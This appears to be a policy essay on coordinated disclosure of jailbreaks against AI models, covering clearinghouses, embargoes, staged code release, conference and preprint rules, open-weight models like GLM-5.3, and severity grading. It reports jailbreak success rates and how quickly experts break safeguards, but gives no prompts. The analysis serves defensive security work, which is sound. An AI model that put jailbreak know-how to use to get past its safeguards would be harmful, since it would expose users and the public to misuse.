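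Before every affected developer can be notified, somebody has to find out who they are. Testing other companies' models costs the finder money and may break those companies' usage rules. CNAS would give this job to the government, which would reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on models from across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement already gives some companies a private way to notify each other. But the announcements the Forum listed up to mid-2025 named only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. That leaves out every Chinese developer and SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

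A shared deadline is also harder to meet than an individual one. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 30 days, all five would meet the deadline in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When any of them misses it, the coordinator must choose between publishing while some users are still exposed and waiting for the slowest company. One compromise is to announce at the deadline that the jailbreak exists and which companies have fixed it, but withhold the technique until a second, final date.

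### Who would run a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give most of this work to an independent clearinghouse. It would verify finders' identities, grade jailbreaks against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify the affected developers and relevant government bodies. It would also host shared data for training filters. After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a fund the developers pay into, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. By comparison, FLARE-AI mainly routes reports to the right people.

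CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, assess them and authorise public disclosure. Government staff could draw on classified knowledge of threats, and developers would find it hard to ignore them. Finders might be warier of reporting to the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence as well as defending systems and sometimes benefits from flaws that stay open. Foreign researchers may not want to ask an American intelligence agency for permission to publish.

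A clearinghouse also needs some power over developers, as CERT/CC has over vendors through its publication deadline. If it needed developers' consent to publish, it could do little more than forward reports, and if it depended on their money, it might hesitate to publish without their consent.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on a black market. Identity checks would deter finders who broke a company's terms from reporting, so a clearinghouse that requires names also needs a safe harbour.

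### Holding back prompts and code

Researchers can publish a jailbreak's results without its prompts. The report could list the models tested, the dates of testing, the success rate, the general class of technique and whether the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Customers and regulators would learn most of what they need. Other researchers could not confirm the finding, though, so a clearinghouse or another trusted body would have to keep the prompts and check them.

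If the technique is simple enough to fit in one sentence, the finder should withhold the description too.

Code can be released in stages, first to the model developers, then to approved researchers and the operators of test suites, and then to everyone once the attack no longer works on current hosted models. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, releasing larger versions during 2019. Software can now rebuild many attacks from a paper's text, so the paper's operational details should follow the same timetable as the code.

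Someone also has to decide who counts as an approved researcher. Requiring a university email address is convenient, but it would exclude the many people who find jailbreaks and don't belong to an institution. Authors can avoid part of the problem by restricting the software that carries out the attack and publishing the software that scored the model's answers, so that anyone can check how they measured success.

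### Conferences and preprint servers

Conferences can enforce disclosure rules because researchers want their papers accepted. In its call for papers, the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted 45 to 90 days' notice to vendors before publication as consistent with authors' ethical duties. But USENIX Security, another leading conference, told authors that year to share their research materials by default and to justify any exception. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, uses a checklist to encourage authors to release code, but lets them answer "no". The checklist also includes a separate question about precautions for data or models with a high risk of misuse.

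An author with working jailbreak code can usually satisfy all these rules by explaining why the code is not public. But authors have a career incentive to release it, since papers with public code get more citations and reviewers may trust them more. A conference could ease this conflict by having its reviewers run sensitive code in private and giving the paper the same credit for reproducibility as one with an open repository.

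Timing is a more serious weakness. A rule that takes effect at acceptance comes too late, because researchers often post a preprint when they submit a paper, months before the conference decides. arXiv's moderators mainly check whether a submission is scholarly and in the right category. Withdrawing a paper leaves its earlier versions online, so authors can't take back a jailbreak they posted by mistake. A preprint server could ask at upload whether a paper describes an unfixed attack and whether the authors have told the developer. It could also offer to hold the paper until a date they choose. Authors could lie, but the questions would at least make them consider reporting the attack.

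### What aggregators could do

Aggregators could wait before covering a jailbreak paper. The effect of this delay depends on how soon a fix arrives. The next table uses the illustrative rates from the earlier Bass example. The technique spreads at the slow feed's rate (p = 0.002 a day) during the delay and at the fast feed's rate (p = 0.01 a day) afterwards, with q = 0.1 throughout. Each figure is the share of possible users who have the technique when the fix arrives.

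| Delay by all feeds | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 14 days | Fix after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| One week | 2% | 13% | 57% |
| Two weeks | 2% | 6% | 44% |

A one-week delay cuts exposure by about half if the developer takes two weeks to fix the jailbreak, but by less than a fifth if the fix takes a month. These figures also depend on every feed applying the delay, including those that readers build for themselves.

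Delays would slow defenders too, unless aggregators sent the paper to developers immediately. An automated service could alert the companies whose models a paper names, then include the paper in its public feed a week later. These alerts would be most useful for the many attack papers whose authors never contacted a developer.

Flags need more care, because a "not yet fixed" label warns defenders but also shows attackers which papers to read first. "Tested on a March version, since fixed" is safer and more informative. Even without a delay, a service could write its summaries of attack papers in the past tense, give the model version and test date, and leave out prompts and direct links to code. These changes would take almost no effort, but readers could still open the paper.

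### Jailbreaks without a complete fix

Any rule that delays disclosure until a flaw is fixed depends on a fix being possible. Resilient Cyber describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. An embargo that lasts until a model is fully robust would therefore never end, and a staged code release would never be completed.

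Supporters of embargoes can answer that an embargo only requires a fix for the reported technique. This is easier to achieve, as Anthropic's response to the June jailbreak showed. CNAS notes that the company's improved defences in January 2026 withstood 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. A rule could define "fixed" as a failure rate confirmed by an outside tester, and set a calendar deadline in case the developer never reaches it.

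Because even a good fix is partial, researchers have reason to withhold the prompts for weapons-related jailbreaks permanently and publish only results.

A deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so publicity had not led to a fix. A clearinghouse could at least rerun old jailbreaks on each new release and publish which ones still work.

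### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for these rules. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The work comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly. An embargo on a new jailbreak technique adds almost no protection when simple techniques already work this well.

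GLM-5.3 also affects how severely jailbreaks of other models are rated. The CJS scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, so if attackers can download GLM-5.3, a Fable 5 jailbreak scores only for what it adds beyond that model. As with Log4Shell, the severity level falls because the alternatives have improved, even though the public is no safer.

The case for disclosure rules is therefore strongest for hosted models that are ahead of the open-weight ones. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 arrived five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. Keeping a jailbreak secret for a few weeks of such a lead can be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

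For open-weight models, the most useful rule is to publish results without prompts. Companies that host copies can add their own filters once they know a safeguard is weak, and customers can choose another model. A clearinghouse could send the technique privately to the largest hosts, though it could never reach everyone with a copy.

### Independent rediscovery

The longer an embargo lasts, the more likely it is that someone else finds the jailbreak and shares it. Experts can find jailbreaks quickly even in well-defended models. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

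The best reply to this objection is that most people who can do that are not low-skill users. A technique known to two expert teams is still out of reach for someone who depends on feeds and ready-made code. Embargoes, restricted code and delayed coverage can keep it that way for a while, but they offer little protection against a foreign intelligence service that can do its own searching.

A clearinghouse could measure how serious the problem is by counting duplicates. If two teams search the same model independently and find n₁ and n₂ jailbreaks, with m in common, a standard estimate of the total number is

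N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams search a model for the same kind of jailbreak, and one finds 40 and the other 30. If six appear on both lists, the model has about 200 jailbreaks of that kind. If 24 do, it has about 50. With 200, a jailbreak that is kept secret is fairly likely to stay secret, but the secrecy protects little because attackers have many alternatives. With 50, secrecy protects more but is less likely to last, so a short embargo and a fast fix are the better choice. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy jailbreaks.

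### Developers as their own graders

A developer that grades a jailbreak as minor can justify a slow fix, a small bounty or no notice to other companies. Public scales limit developers' discretion but leave some important choices open. Someone still has to choose the tools for comparison when scoring capability gain, as Anthropic did in June, and judge whether a private finding is easy to repeat when scoring discoverability. The floor in the CJS draft prevents a developer from lowering the calculated level, but not from entering low scores to produce it.

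Companies can fairly reply that they know their systems best and that outsiders often can't test a jailbreak without their help. The newsletter Resilient Cyber accepts a company draft as a starting point but doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies being evaluated. It would prefer to develop one through OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead plan by early 2027 to set up a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

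Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a check that would work under either arrangement. A finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often it did so. An auditor could also review a random sample of reports that nobody had appealed, since finders who signed confidentiality agreements may not know how the developer graded similar jailbreaks. If outside experts consistently graded the same reports one level higher than the developer did, its fix times would also need to be reassessed, because jailbreaks it had marked as minor may have been given too low a priority.
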